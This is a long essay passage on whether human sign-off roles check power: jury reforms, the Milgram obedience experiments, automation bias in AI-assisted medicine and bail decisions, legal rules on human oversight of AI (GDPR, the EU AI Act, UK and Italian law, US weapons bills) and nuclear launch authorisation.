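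Organised lawyers made it politically harder for the government to act in England, as they had in Pakistan, but they won on the part of the bill that was easiest to explain to the public, which was replacing a jury with a judge. Rules about who allocates a case or who needs permission to appeal are harder to explain. Indian and South African juries had few defenders of any kind because the public had little attachment to them.

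Governments can remove these roles more easily in an emergency, and the lasting effect depends on whether the measure ends. Britain reversed its wartime changes to juries, but Northern Ireland's judge-alone trials have continued in a narrower form for over half a century. Some MPs wanted the English bill's jury clauses to expire in certain circumstances, so that the government would have to justify them again. The renewals in Northern Ireland suggest that an expiry date guarantees little beyond a vote.

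Efficiency arguments are harder to resist than emergency arguments because a backlog can last for decades and do real harm. They also need checking, as Hughes showed. A government that wants to weaken a role can underfund it and then cite the delays, though I know of no evidence that any British government did this on purpose.

AI could strengthen or weaken this argument. The Ministry of Justice plans to use it to help schedule cases, which would slightly ease the pressure on juries. But if software speeds up everything except the human decision, that decision becomes the main cause of delay and an obvious target for reform.

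Governments can also revive measures that were defeated or repealed. The Lawyer's *Right to trial by jury bill ditched* reports that the House of Lords voted 222 to 126 in 2000 against an earlier bill to limit defendants' right to choose a jury. Parliament passed a law allowing judge-alone fraud trials in 2003, never brought it into force, and repealed it in 2012. Both ideas returned in 2026.

The failed attempts in this record are mostly those that ended in a public fight. When a minister drops a plan because a colleague privately objects, there is no bill or vote to record, so governments probably fail more often than the known cases suggest. Protest may also have played a smaller part in those unrecorded failures than it did in Roosevelt's. Some quiet successes are missing too, such as when a government never fills a vacancy.

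## Experiments and field data on whether human reviewers say no

A government doesn't need to abolish a sign-off role if the people who hold it approve whatever reaches them. Court records and case reports are a poor guide to how often that happens. Experiments are a better guide because the researcher chooses whom to ask and counts both those who go along and those who refuse.

### Milgram's obedience experiments

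For *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963), Stanley Milgram recruited 40 men from around New Haven through an advertisement for research on memory at Yale University. Each became a "teacher" who had to shock another volunteer for every wrong answer, moving up one switch each time from 15 to 450 volts. The supposed volunteer was an actor and the shocks were fake. At 300 volts the actor pounded on the wall, and after 315 he fell silent. When a teacher hesitated, the experimenter used up to four set phrases, starting with "Please continue" and ending with "You have no other choice, you must go on".

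Twenty-six of the 40 participants went to 450 volts, and nobody stopped before 300. Yale students who read a description of the experiment had predicted, on average, that about 1% of people would reach 450 volts.

Milgram ran more than 20 versions of his obedience experiment. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) pooled the 21 that could be compared and found that 43.6% of 740 participants continued to the maximum shock.

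| Version | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Learner only pounds on the wall | 26 of 40 |
| Learner cries out from the next room | 25 of 40 |
| Someone else presses the switch | 37 of 40 |
| Experimenter leaves the room | 9 of 40 |
| Learner is a friend or relative | 3 of 20 |
| Two fellow teachers refuse first | 4 of 40 |

In the last version, two actors posing as fellow teachers quit partway through, and the experimenter told the participant to carry on without them. 10% continued to the end, compared with about 63% in the otherwise similar version where the learner cries out.

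That difference matters a lot when a ruler needs only one willing signer. If any one of ten officials may sign, and each refuses as often as Milgram's participants did when nobody else had refused, all ten would refuse about once in 18,000 attempts. If the third and later officials knew that the first two had refused, and each then refused 90% of the time, all ten would refuse in about 6% of attempts. The ruler would still usually get the signature, but all ten would be about a thousand times more likely to refuse.

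The version in which 37 of 40 participants obeyed is less encouraging. They read out the questions while someone else gave the shocks. An official who signs a detention order is in much the same position, since other people make the arrest.

### What replications and critics changed

In *Replicating Milgram*, Burger (2009) made the experiment more humane by stopping at 150 volts, when the learner first demands to be let out. Of Milgram's participants who went past that point, 79% had continued to the maximum voltage. Time's *Replicating Milgram* reports that 70% of Burger's participants were willing to continue past 150 volts, compared with 83% in Milgram's equivalent version, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

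Milgram's finding that people obey less after seeing peers refuse held up less well. Burger had 30 people watch another teacher refuse at 90 volts, and about 63% were still willing to continue. This wasn't a direct test of Milgram's finding, because Burger used one refuser instead of two, and that person quit before the learner had protested. But Milgram's drop in obedience to 4 in 40 comes from a single small group in the 1960s, and one early refusal may not be enough to produce it.

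Experiments repeatedly find that most people obey instructions to give electric shocks up to 150 volts. In Poland, *Perpetrator as a Potential Victim* (2017) found that 35 of 40 people pressed all ten switches. Grzyb and Dolinski tested another 80 people in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (2025). Of those who only examined the learner, 90% pressed all ten, compared with 77.5% of those who had first taught him the material. The difference may be due to chance, though the teachers also needed more prompting.

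Critics have mostly disputed what the results mean. *New analysis suggests most Milgram participants realised the "obedience experiments" were not really dangerous* (Jarrett, 2017) reports on research suggesting that people continued partly because they trusted that nobody would get hurt. It also describes the theory of "engaged followership", in which participants continue because they believe in the scientific cause. Grzyb and Dolinski doubt this theory, citing a recent experiment in which people obeyed just as often when they thought they were helping with a marketing test.

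Tapes of the original sessions raise another difficulty for that theory. David Kaposi and David Sumeghy listened to 136 of them (Petrova, 2026, *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments*). For each shock, teachers had to complete a sequence of five steps, including reading the question and announcing the voltage. Everyone who went to 450 volts broke the procedure at some point, on average in 48.4% of their sequences. Most often they read the next question over the learner's screams, so he had no chance of answering. People who eventually quit broke the rules in only 30.6% of the sequences they completed.

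The obedient teachers skipped or spoiled the steps that were supposed to justify a shock, but always pressed the lever. This looks a lot like rubber-stamping, though we can't tell from the recordings whether stress or indifference caused it.

### Automation bias

People who review an AI system's output usually have a recommendation they may reject and no experimenter pressing them to accept it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, defines automation bias as the tendency to accept automated recommendations while disregarding contradictory information. The bias can also lead to inaction, and *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (2026) describes clinicians who miss a problem because the software did not flag it.

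*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) cites a finding that automation bias caused 45.5% of the errors doctors made with AI help, as a sign that a legal duty of human oversight can fail in practice. The figure comes from *Artificial intelligence suppression as a strategy to mitigate artificial intelligence automation bias* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2023), and it is less alarming in context.

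Forty clinicians from 20 hospitals judged whether a ligament was torn in each of 200 knee scans. They read every scan twice, two weeks apart, once with an AI diagnosis and once without, in random order. The AI raised their average accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%. With its help they made 290 errors in 8,000 readings, and in 132 of those (45.5%) the AI was wrong and the clinician gave the right answer without it. The AI corrected clinicians in 833 readings, about six times as many as the 132 (under 2% of all readings) in which it misled them.

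Even the 132 may be too high, because doctors who read the same scan twice sometimes change their minds without prompting. When a clinician working alone had been right and the AI was wrong, the clinician kept the right answer about three-quarters of the time.

These clinicians were well prepared, which should worry anyone designing an oversight role. Wang and colleagues showed them examples of the AI's mistakes, displayed its confidence in each diagnosis and warned them not to rely on it completely. In interviews afterwards, every clinician denied that the AI had misled them.

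Other experiments found larger effects. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammography study in which 27 radiologists read 50 scans with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong (the match with Wang's figure is a coincidence). Inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. These results compare good advice with bad, so they overstate the harm relative to having no advice. Real products should also be wrong less often than 12 times in 40.

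Wrong advice from chatbots has a similar effect. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors six written cases along with advice from ChatGPT. All the doctors had taken 20 hours of training in using AI. For half of them, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. That group averaged 73.3%, against 84.9% for the group whose advice had no planted errors.

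Explanations, a popular remedy, help less than one might hope. Miliard, in *JAMA research*, describes a 2023 American experiment in which clinicians diagnosed hospital patients with help from deliberately biased models. The bad advice cut their accuracy by about 11 percentage points, and by about 9 when the models also showed which parts of the image they had relied on.

### Judges and risk scores

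Judges, by contrast, often depart from the recommendations they receive about releasing defendants before trial. Many American courts give them a score that estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or commit another crime if released, but the judge still makes the decision.

In 2011 Kentucky made pretrial risk scores mandatory and told judges to release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without cash bail unless the judge had a reason not to. Megan Stevenson found in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) that the law only slightly increased releases, and that judges gradually returned to their old habits. Alex Albright found in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019) that judges were more likely to override the recommended leniency for Black moderate-risk defendants than for similar white defendants.

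A judge who rejects software's recommendation isn't necessarily protecting anyone from the state. Voters and newspapers may blame a judge who releases someone who then commits a crime, but hardly anyone finds out when a judge jails a person who would have stayed out of trouble.

Dane County, Wisconsin, ran the best-known randomised test between 2017 and 2019. Judges saw a risk score before deciding on bail in about half of some 1,900 cases. Imai and colleagues reported in 2023 that the score had little overall effect on judges' decisions or defendants' later behaviour. *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (2025), by some of the same researchers, used the trial to compare judges with software. Seeing the score did not make judges' bail decisions more accurate, but replacing the judge with the score, or with a large language model, would have made the decisions worse.

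*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), by Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang, reports less favorable results for judges. In the bail system they studied, 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of those did no better than if they had chosen at random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. The two studies used different scores, places and methods, so they can both be right.

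A similar pattern appears outside the courts. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) discusses a review of more than 100 studies, which found that people and AI together did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. Pairing them hurt performance when the AI was better alone and helped when the person was. If this continues to hold, a growing share of human overrides will be mistakes as the software improves. An agency could then have honest reasons to discourage its staff from overriding the system, and its reviewers could lose the habit of saying no.

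### Three hundred thousand denials

Many American states require a doctor to review a claim before a health insurer can reject it as medically unnecessary. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on how the insurer Cigna met that requirement. Its software picked out claims in which the treatment did not match a list of accepted diagnoses, and company doctors signed the denials in batches. Over two months in 2022, the doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to submit 50 denials.

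Cigna replied that the software did simple sorting, that the reviews came after treatment and so denied nobody care, and that the process helped doctors get paid faster. Some of the denials were surely correct, but nobody can judge a medical claim in 1.2 seconds, so the reviewers were signing off on claims they had not reviewed.

The reviews took about 100 hours of doctors' time. At one minute per claim they would have taken 5,000 hours, roughly what two or three full-time doctors work in a year. A large insurer can afford that, but a company that sees the signature as a formality has no reason to pay for it. The doctors also did not face the licensing risks that an engineer faces for sealing bad drawings.

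*The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) argues that, in general, people come to depend on a polished draft when approving it takes much less effort than checking the record behind it. Control then passes to whoever decides what the draft contains. Niu draws the idea from imperial China, where ministers and eunuchs gained power by controlling which documents reached the emperor. Prosecutors similarly control which evidence grand jurors see.

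### Green's critique and the replies

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that they rest on the untested assumption that people can do this. Since the evidence suggests people mostly can't, the policies offer little protection, and they also do harm. Wilson and colleagues quote his charge that such rules "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms in government". An agency can justify adopting a bad system by saying that a person will check it, and then blame that person when it fails.

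Green doesn't want to remove human reviewers, but he would require an agency to show that an algorithm suits the decision and that the planned oversight works before it uses either. The public would then have a say. It is sensible to put the burden of proof on the agency, though one that wanted a rubber stamp could probably find a study to support it.

One way to make the reviewer's job more realistic is to have people commit to their own answer before they see the machine's. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this and similar methods in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) and found that they reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, though participants liked them least. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* (2026) recommends recording the clinician's first opinion, the AI's result and the final decision. A hospital could then count how often its staff abandon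 a correct judgment and identify reviewers who never disagree with the AI.

Software can also withhold its weak advice. Wang and colleagues estimated that withholding the AI's diagnosis in the range where it misled people most would have cut the misleading cases by 41.7%. Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026) have since studied a related method in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions can improve human-artificial intelligence collaborative performance*. This approach suits a hospital, but in a politically sensitive role it would give whoever sets the filter more control over what the reviewer sees.

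Giving reviewers more time is a simpler remedy, but it costs more. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked psychologists and computer scientists to check an AI's grading of 82 exam answers in 20 minutes, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, argues that agencies should test whether a task leaves enough time for scrutiny, and whether staff can still spot failures after long use of a system that is usually right. He also argues that staff should be able to exercise their right to override in practice.

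An official's freedom to refuse depends on job security. Faas and colleagues draw on a theory that an effective overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge, control over their own actions and the motivation to do the job properly. A civil servant could have all four and still sign, because a manager who tracks overrides can dismiss the people who override most often.

### Correcting a mistake and refusing an order

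In the AI experiments, every task has a right answer, and reviewers fail by missing it. But an unjust order can have the right name and address and cite a valid statute, and a reviewer who checks only for errors would approve it, however skilled they are. Skill at catching errors is also a poor guide to whether someone would refuse an unjust order. A doctor who trusts software too much when reading mammograms might refuse without hesitation to certify a healthy dissident as insane.

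The incentives also differ. A hospital generally wants its doctors to catch the AI's mistakes, while a ruler who gives an unlawful order wants it carried out. Rates of automation bias therefore don't show how many officials would obey such an order. They are more relevant to whether an official would notice that something was wrong, particularly if software had prepared the file and placed the one unusual case among hundreds of ordinary ones.

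Experiments on obedience come closer to measuring refusal. In *When the brain says "No!"*, participants in a brain scanner heard orders to give another person real, mildly painful shocks, and earned five euro cents for each one they gave. *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience* (2025) reports that all 53 military officer cadets in its results refused at least once. Between 62% and 66% refused at least a tenth of the time, depending on the session, compared with 71% to 75% of civilians in earlier work. Six cadets refused more than 90% of the orders to shock.

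These people could refuse without arguing with anyone by pressing a button marked "no shock", whereas Milgram's participants had to refuse the experimenter directly. Grzyb and Dolinski cite an analysis of Milgram's experiments in which about 11% of people continued to the end in versions where stopping required no direct confrontation, compared with about 55% where it did. Those versions differed in other ways too, and no participant in any of these studies risked a career by refusing, but the gap is a reason to give officials a routine way to decline, such as a box on the form or a secret vote.

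## What the texts of AI laws allow a human overseer to stop

A reviewer willing to say no still needs the legal power to do so. Laws on automated decisions have addressed that power since 1978, when France passed an early data protection law. In 1974, *Le Monde* had revealed a French government plan to link its files on citizens through a single identity number.

The French law was stricter with courts than with anyone else. When a court's decision involved judging someone's behaviour, the court could not base it even partly on automated processing that profiled their personality. Public authorities and companies only had to avoid making such a profile the sole basis of a decision, so an official could read the computer's profile, agree with it and sign. On its face, the rule for courts would forbid the risk scores that many American judges see when they decide on bail.

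France has kept the rule for courts but loosened the one for officials. Since 2018, its authorities have been able to make many individual decisions entirely by algorithm. The Constitutional Council accepted this on condition that the agency using an algorithm can explain in detail how it works. This rules out software that changes its own rules without the agency's control.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

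The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, resembles France's weaker rule. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly serious way. Lawyers widely read this as requiring a person in the decision process, as Baum and Laux (2026) note in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*. The right belongs to the person the decision affects and doesn't allow the official who takes part in the decision to refuse.

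An organisation can still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it. People whose contract or consent allowed the automation can demand that a human step in. Article 22 does not explicitly give the same right to people whose cases were automated under a statute. The statute only has to include "suitable measures" to protect them. A government with a majority in parliament can therefore pass a law that removes the human from the decision.

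Since 2017, a German authority may issue a fully automated decision if a law permits it and the decision involves no discretion or room for judgment. This rule lets machines take over ministerial duties but leaves people the decisions they could lawfully refuse to make. A machine in Kim Davis's job would have issued the marriage licences at once, but it would also carry out a much worse statute just as promptly.

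The EU's top court made token human involvement riskier in December 2023. A lender had rejected a loan applicant in Germany after SCHUFA, a credit agency, supplied an unfavourable score. SCHUFA would not disclose how it had weighted the information, and argued that it only produced a number and the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, companies could avoid Article 22 by having one firm calculate the score and another sign off on the decision.

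An appeal court in Amsterdam had reached a similar conclusion about Uber that April. Uber had cut off several drivers after its software flagged them for fraud, and the court found that the supposed staff review of those cases was little more than a symbolic act.

These rulings make rubber-stamping punishable, but only if the person who lost the loan or the job suspects that no human really reviewed the decision and then sues or complains to a regulator. Police work on criminal cases falls under a separate EU directive, which lets national law authorise automated decisions as long as the person affected can get a human to intervene.

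### Approving a decision and intervening in one

Baum and Laux compare a person who must approve each decision to a gate. They compare a person who may intervene to a switch, because the process keeps running until somebody turns it off. These roles correspond to levels 5 and 6 on a well-known scale of automation from 2000. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the human vetoes the suggestion within a limited time. On the scale, this is one more step towards automation, but Baum and Laux argue that it gives the human a different kind of role.

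Suppose software proposes 1,000 benefit cuts a day and officials have time to check only 100. The other 900 wait if every cut needs approval, but take effect unread if the officials may only intervene. If all the officials walked out in protest, they would stop every cut under an approval rule but none under an intervention rule.

Baum and Laux think a well-prepared person who can stop an AI system may protect people better than someone who must sign off on each decision and approves everything. They are probably right about catching mistakes, given how readily reviewers defer to software. But required sign-off has an advantage against a ruler that doesn't depend on the reviewer's skill or attention, because the reviewer can block a decision by doing nothing.

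An overseer who reads the system's logs once a week can change how it handles next week's cases, but the decisions in those logs have already taken effect.

### Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024. Its oversight duties cover "high-risk" systems, including many that police forces, border agencies, courts, employers and lenders use. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires companies to design these systems so that people can oversee them in use. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, disregard or override the output, and stop the system.

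Bauer points out that Article 14 requires the human overseer to be able to override the system, not just to be present. Likewise, under the Commission's draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, a company cannot avoid that classification by adding a human who is unable in practice to overturn the result.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act gives the overseer a broad version of what Baum and Laux call a switch. The overseer may decide in any particular situation not to use the output, and the article does not limit that power to technical faults. Its stated aim includes reducing risks to fundamental rights, so an overseer who stopped a system because it was treating people unjustly could reasonably claim to be doing their job.

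The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the organisation that uses an AI system, called the deployer, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority". The deployer therefore picks its own overseer, and the article preserves its freedom to organise its own resources. The article does not forbid the deployer to move or dismiss an overseer who stops the system too often, although ordinary employment law may offer some protection.

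EU legislators had already written such a protection into the GDPR, which forbids an organisation to dismiss or penalise its data protection officer for doing the job. The AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower rules to people who report breaches of the Act, but an overseer who overrides a lawful system has no breach to report.

Article 14 does require human sign-off in one case. When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. If each would wrongly confirm a false match 10% of the time, independently of the other, both would do so only 1% of the time. But EU or national law can waive the two-person check as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match could get someone detained or deported.

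The Act's strongest sign-off roles are in its rules on police use of facial recognition. Under Article 5, police who want to identify people live in public places need approval from a judge or an independent authority. In an emergency, they may start without approval and request it within 24 hours. If it is refused, they must stop immediately and delete the results. To search recorded footage for a suspect, police must request authorisation beforehand or within 48 hours, unless they are first identifying a suspect from facts directly linked to the crime. A judge or an administrative body can give this authorisation, and here the Act does not require the body to be independent.

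The Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them. A general who used AI to plan the seizure of a parliament would not have to appoint an overseer under the Act, but a police force that borrowed the same system for ordinary policing would have to follow its rules.

### A safeguard postponed before it applied

The duties in Articles 14 and 26 were due to apply to most high-risk systems on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and took effect on 27 July.

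| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone, such as those for policing, hiring, education and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Built into regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The National Law Review warns companies not to treat the omnibus as a general pause, and the Act's bans, including the limits on live facial recognition, have applied since February 2025. There was also a decent reason for the delay, since the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow were late and a duty protects very few people if nobody knows how to meet it.

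No overseer had yet taken up the new role under the AI Act, so nobody could draw on experience to defend it, as lawyers had done for English juries. A government can postpone a role like this more easily than it can abolish one that people already rely on.

Even in its original form, the Act gave public authorities until August 2030 to bring their existing high-risk systems into compliance. Bauer argues that until the new dates arrive, contracts will determine whether a human fallback is real, if anything does. The Commission has also withdrawn a proposed AI Liability Directive that would have eased problems of evidence for people who sue over AI.

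### Britain loosens the rule and Italy tightens it

Britain kept the GDPR's Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations may now make most significant decisions entirely by machine, but they must tell the person affected, consider any comments, and involve a human if the person asks for one or contests the result. The stricter approach now applies mainly to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records or political opinions.

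This replaces a required human step with one that someone outside the organisation has to request. Most people will probably be content with a quick answer from a machine, and those who aren't can object. But the official who once had to take part in every decision now sees only the cases in which someone complains.

The British act sets a higher standard for human involvement, which has to be "meaningful". It also lets ministers define by regulation which cases meet that standard. A future government could lower it without passing a new act, though both houses of Parliament would have to approve the regulations.

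Italy took the opposite approach for its courts in September 2025. Law 132 allows courts to use AI, but only magistrates, who in Italy include prosecutors as well as judges, may decide how to interpret the law, how to assess facts and evidence, and how to rule. The EU's AI Act contains a similar principle for courts, but only in its preamble, which is not legally binding.

The Italian rule protects a sign-off role that was already strong, because the government cannot dismiss a judge for ruling against it and the losing party can appeal. A judge could still sign a software-written draft without reading it properly, and the losing party might never know. The same law requires public bodies to use AI only to support officials who remain responsible for the decisions, but those officials lack a judge's independence.

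### Human judgment in American weapons rules

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each strike, though people often read the phrase that way. Senior officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but the deputy defence secretary can waive that review for urgent military need. All of these officials answer to the president, whose administration can also rescind the directive.

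In March 2026 Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced a bill to write some limits into law. According to her office's *AI Guardrails Act*, the bill would forbid the Defense Department to use AI to launch nuclear weapons, for domestic mass surveillance, or in lethal autonomous weapons without human involvement. Responsible Statecraft's *Lawmakers pump brakes on military AI — sort of* reports that the defence secretary could waive the limits on autonomous weapons in "extraordinary circumstances".

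The nuclear clause shows how a rule can require a human decision without checking anyone's power. According to Slotkin's summary, the launch decision rests "solely with the Commander in Chief". The clause prevents a machine from starting a nuclear war, but gives nobody a veto over a president who decides to start one.

Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, introduced a tougher bill in June. Senior defence officials would have to approve "high-consequence" uses of AI, such as lethal targeting and cyber operations, and notify Congress. The defence secretary could use fully autonomous weapons only if Congress passed a joint resolution of approval. The bill does not cover semi-autonomous weapons or systems for defensive purposes, so the Pentagon might describe many of the systems it buys in those terms to avoid these requirements.

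Critics quoted by Responsible Statecraft doubted both bills. Roberto González, an anthropologist who studies military technology, questioned the value of a sign-off from Emil Michael, an under secretary of defence and former Uber executive who has championed military AI. He also thought Slotkin's bill could be meaningless because it doesn't define "appropriate". Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association considered the exceptions strict, but conceded that the department would find a way to bypass Congress if it was determined to.

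Neither bill has become law. Slotkin expected her text to go into the annual defence policy bill, but the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of that bill, finished on 10 June, mostly follows a different text by her fellow Democrats Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft would write the "appropriate levels of human judgment" standard into law. The draft would also require that operators be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and take manual control, and that the system record how it selected its targets. It would ban AI from any decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

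The draft bill relies on the Pentagon's testing office to check that these weapons work as expected. The administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds, so the duty could remain in law without the staff to enforce it. One expert told Small Wars Journal that without ways to hold people accountable, the bill might preserve only "the appearance of human control".

The defence bill then stalled for reasons that had little to do with AI. On 14 July a Senate vote to open debate failed by 50 to 46, according to MeriTalk. The House passed its own version by 216 to 212 (Breaking Defense's *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate* (2026)). *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) reports that Senate leaders were preparing on 3 December to attach the bill to a package that would keep the government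 open. Negotiators were still working on the deal and could drop or rewrite the AI clauses.

Anthropic tried to impose similar limits by contract, refusing to let the Pentagon use its AI for fully autonomous targeting or for spying on Americans. In March the Pentagon cut the company off from government contracts and labelled it a supply chain risk, which led to a court battle. The Pentagon easily found replacements. Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and SpaceX all agreed to let it use their systems on classified networks for any lawful purpose.

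### The clauses compared

| Clause | Must a person approve? | Who chooses that person? | Protected from dismissal for refusing? | Who enforces it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Usually, unless a contract, consent or a law allows otherwise | The organisation | No | Regulators and courts |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | No, but someone must be able to intervene | The deployer | No | Regulators, from December 2027 |
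| AI Act, two-person biometric check | Yes, with police and border exceptions | The deployer | No | Regulators, from December 2027 |
| AI Act, live facial recognition | Yes | The state, outside the police | Judges are | Regulators and courts |
| UK act of 2025 | Rarely; the person affected can ask for a human | The organisation | No | Regulator and courts |
| Italy's Law 132, courts | Yes | The judicial system | Yes | Higher courts |
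| Directive 3000.09 | For some new weapons, not each strike | The president and defence secretary | No | The Pentagon |
| Gillibrand's bill, autonomous weapons | Yes, Congress | Voters | Yes | Mainly Congress |
| Senate committee draft | Not each strike | The military | No | The Pentagon and Congress |

The "no" entries in the dismissal column mean only that the clause itself offers no protection. Other laws may protect a civil servant or soldier.

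### Catching errors and checking the deployer

Most of these clauses would help correct a machine's mistakes, but they would help much less when the organisation using the machine is the problem. An overseer whom a ministry appoints, trains and can dismiss is poorly placed to stop that ministry from doing what it wants.

Article 26 arguably does more than this. It requires a deployer to give its overseers authority, and a deployer that dismissed people for overriding the system would struggle to show that it had done so. This reading is plausible, but courts can't apply the duty to most systems before December 2027. Evidence would also be hard to get. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, notes that a regulator can see that a deployer assigned and trained someone, but can't easily see whether that person is able to overrule the machine. A deployer that breaks Article 26 faces a fine of up to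 €15 million, or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover if that is higher. Each EU country decides how far its own public bodies can be fined.

Baum and Laux suggest spreading oversight over several levels, so that someone with more distance reviews the work of the person at the front line. This could work well in a company, but in a government every level may report to the same minister, in which case adding levels brings little independence.

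The clauses that do check the deployer give the power of approval to someone outside its chain of command. Italian judges are outside the government's control, as are the judges whom police must ask for permission to scan a crowd. Gillibrand's bill would likewise require approval from Congress. Legislators could make ordinary overseers somewhat more independent by giving them the protection from dismissal that data protection officers already have, but the deployer would still appoint them and could choose people unlikely to refuse.

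## Systems in operation that need several people to authorise an act

Multi-party authorisation, which requires two or more people to approve an act, is one possible remedy for a compliant overseer. Banks use it for large transfers, and armed forces use it for nuclear weapons.

### The two-person rule

The American military's two-person rule requires at least two authorised people to be present whenever anyone works with a nuclear weapon. Each must know enough to notice if the other does something wrong. The rule guards against one person who is malicious, confused or careless.

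*All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) describes how officers authorise the launch of land-based missiles. Five crews of two officers control each squadron of 50 missiles. When a launch order arrives, each crew checks the order's codes against a sealed card from a safe and enters the number of the war plan. The two officers then turn their keys together, which counts as one vote to launch, and a launch needs votes from two of the five crews.

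One officer cannot cast a vote alone, and two who conspire in the same bunker still have only one vote. But the rule also makes it hard to block a launch by refusing. If k of n must approve an act, blocking it takes n − k + 1 refusals, so four of the five crews would have to refuse. Four officers could stop the launch if each sat in a different bunker, but six in three bunkers could not. If each officer independently had a 10% chance of refusing, the squadron would still launch over 99% of the time.

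The rule had gaps even against rogue operators. Bruce Blair, a missile officer in the early 1970s who later studied nuclear command, said he had worked out how to launch at least 150 missiles without authorisation, according to Slate's *An Unsung Hero of the Nuclear Age* (2011).

### The president's order

The president can order a strike without anyone else's agreement. The president reads out a code to prove their identity, and the Pentagon's command centre can send the order to the crews about a minute later. The officers there verify that the order is authentic, but they have no formal right to veto it. Military leaders must transmit and carry out the president's decision, according to the Congressional Research Service.

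The defence secretary has no veto either. The historian Alex Wellerstein once thought the secretary's involvement might be essential, but changed his mind after finding Air Force doctrine from 2015 in which the order goes from the president to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (*The President and the Bomb, Part III*, 2017). William Perry, a former defence secretary, confirmed this.

This system began as a check on generals. In August 1945, President Truman said there would be no more atomic attacks unless he expressly ordered them (Ideastream Public Media, 2017), which made the president's sign-off a requirement for any further attack. During the Cold War the system also had to be fast, because a president warned of incoming missiles might have less than ten minutes to decide. Blair told NPR's David Welna that the system is built to "bypass almost everyone".

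Officers must still refuse an unlawful order, but a crew in a bunker doesn't know why an order was given. Only a few senior officers would know enough to object. Robert Kehler, one of their former commanders, told Knight-Boyle that if a president called without warning to order a strike, they should ask for more information rather than say no. Such questions could cause a delay, as Colonel Kim's did over Seoul. The delay would be shorter in a war, when a president could more easily argue that a strike was lawful.

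### Harold Hering's question

In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major who had flown rescue missions in Vietnam, was training to launch missiles. Bunk's *What if the President Ordering a Nuclear Attack isn't Sane?* says he asked his teacher after class how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. Slate adds that he wanted to know how he could tell the order was lawful.

The Air Force replied that this was beyond his "need to know". It removed him from the course, and after two years of appeals he had to leave the service. He became a lorry driver and later a counsellor.

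Hering, who had not refused any order, told a board of inquiry that his oath required him to carry out only lawful ones. The Air Force had a reason to worry, since an enemy might doubt the threat of retaliation if launch crews stopped to debate an order. But if a service removes people who ask whether an order is lawful, only those who don't ask will hold the keys, and the role loses its independence before anyone gives an order.

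### What Schlesinger said he did

In the summer of 1974, as the Watergate scandal was ending Richard Nixon's presidency, Defence Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly added his own requirement for a second approval. In the version TIME repeats, he instructed that certain presidential orders, especially nuclear ones, be cleared with him or Henry Kissinger.

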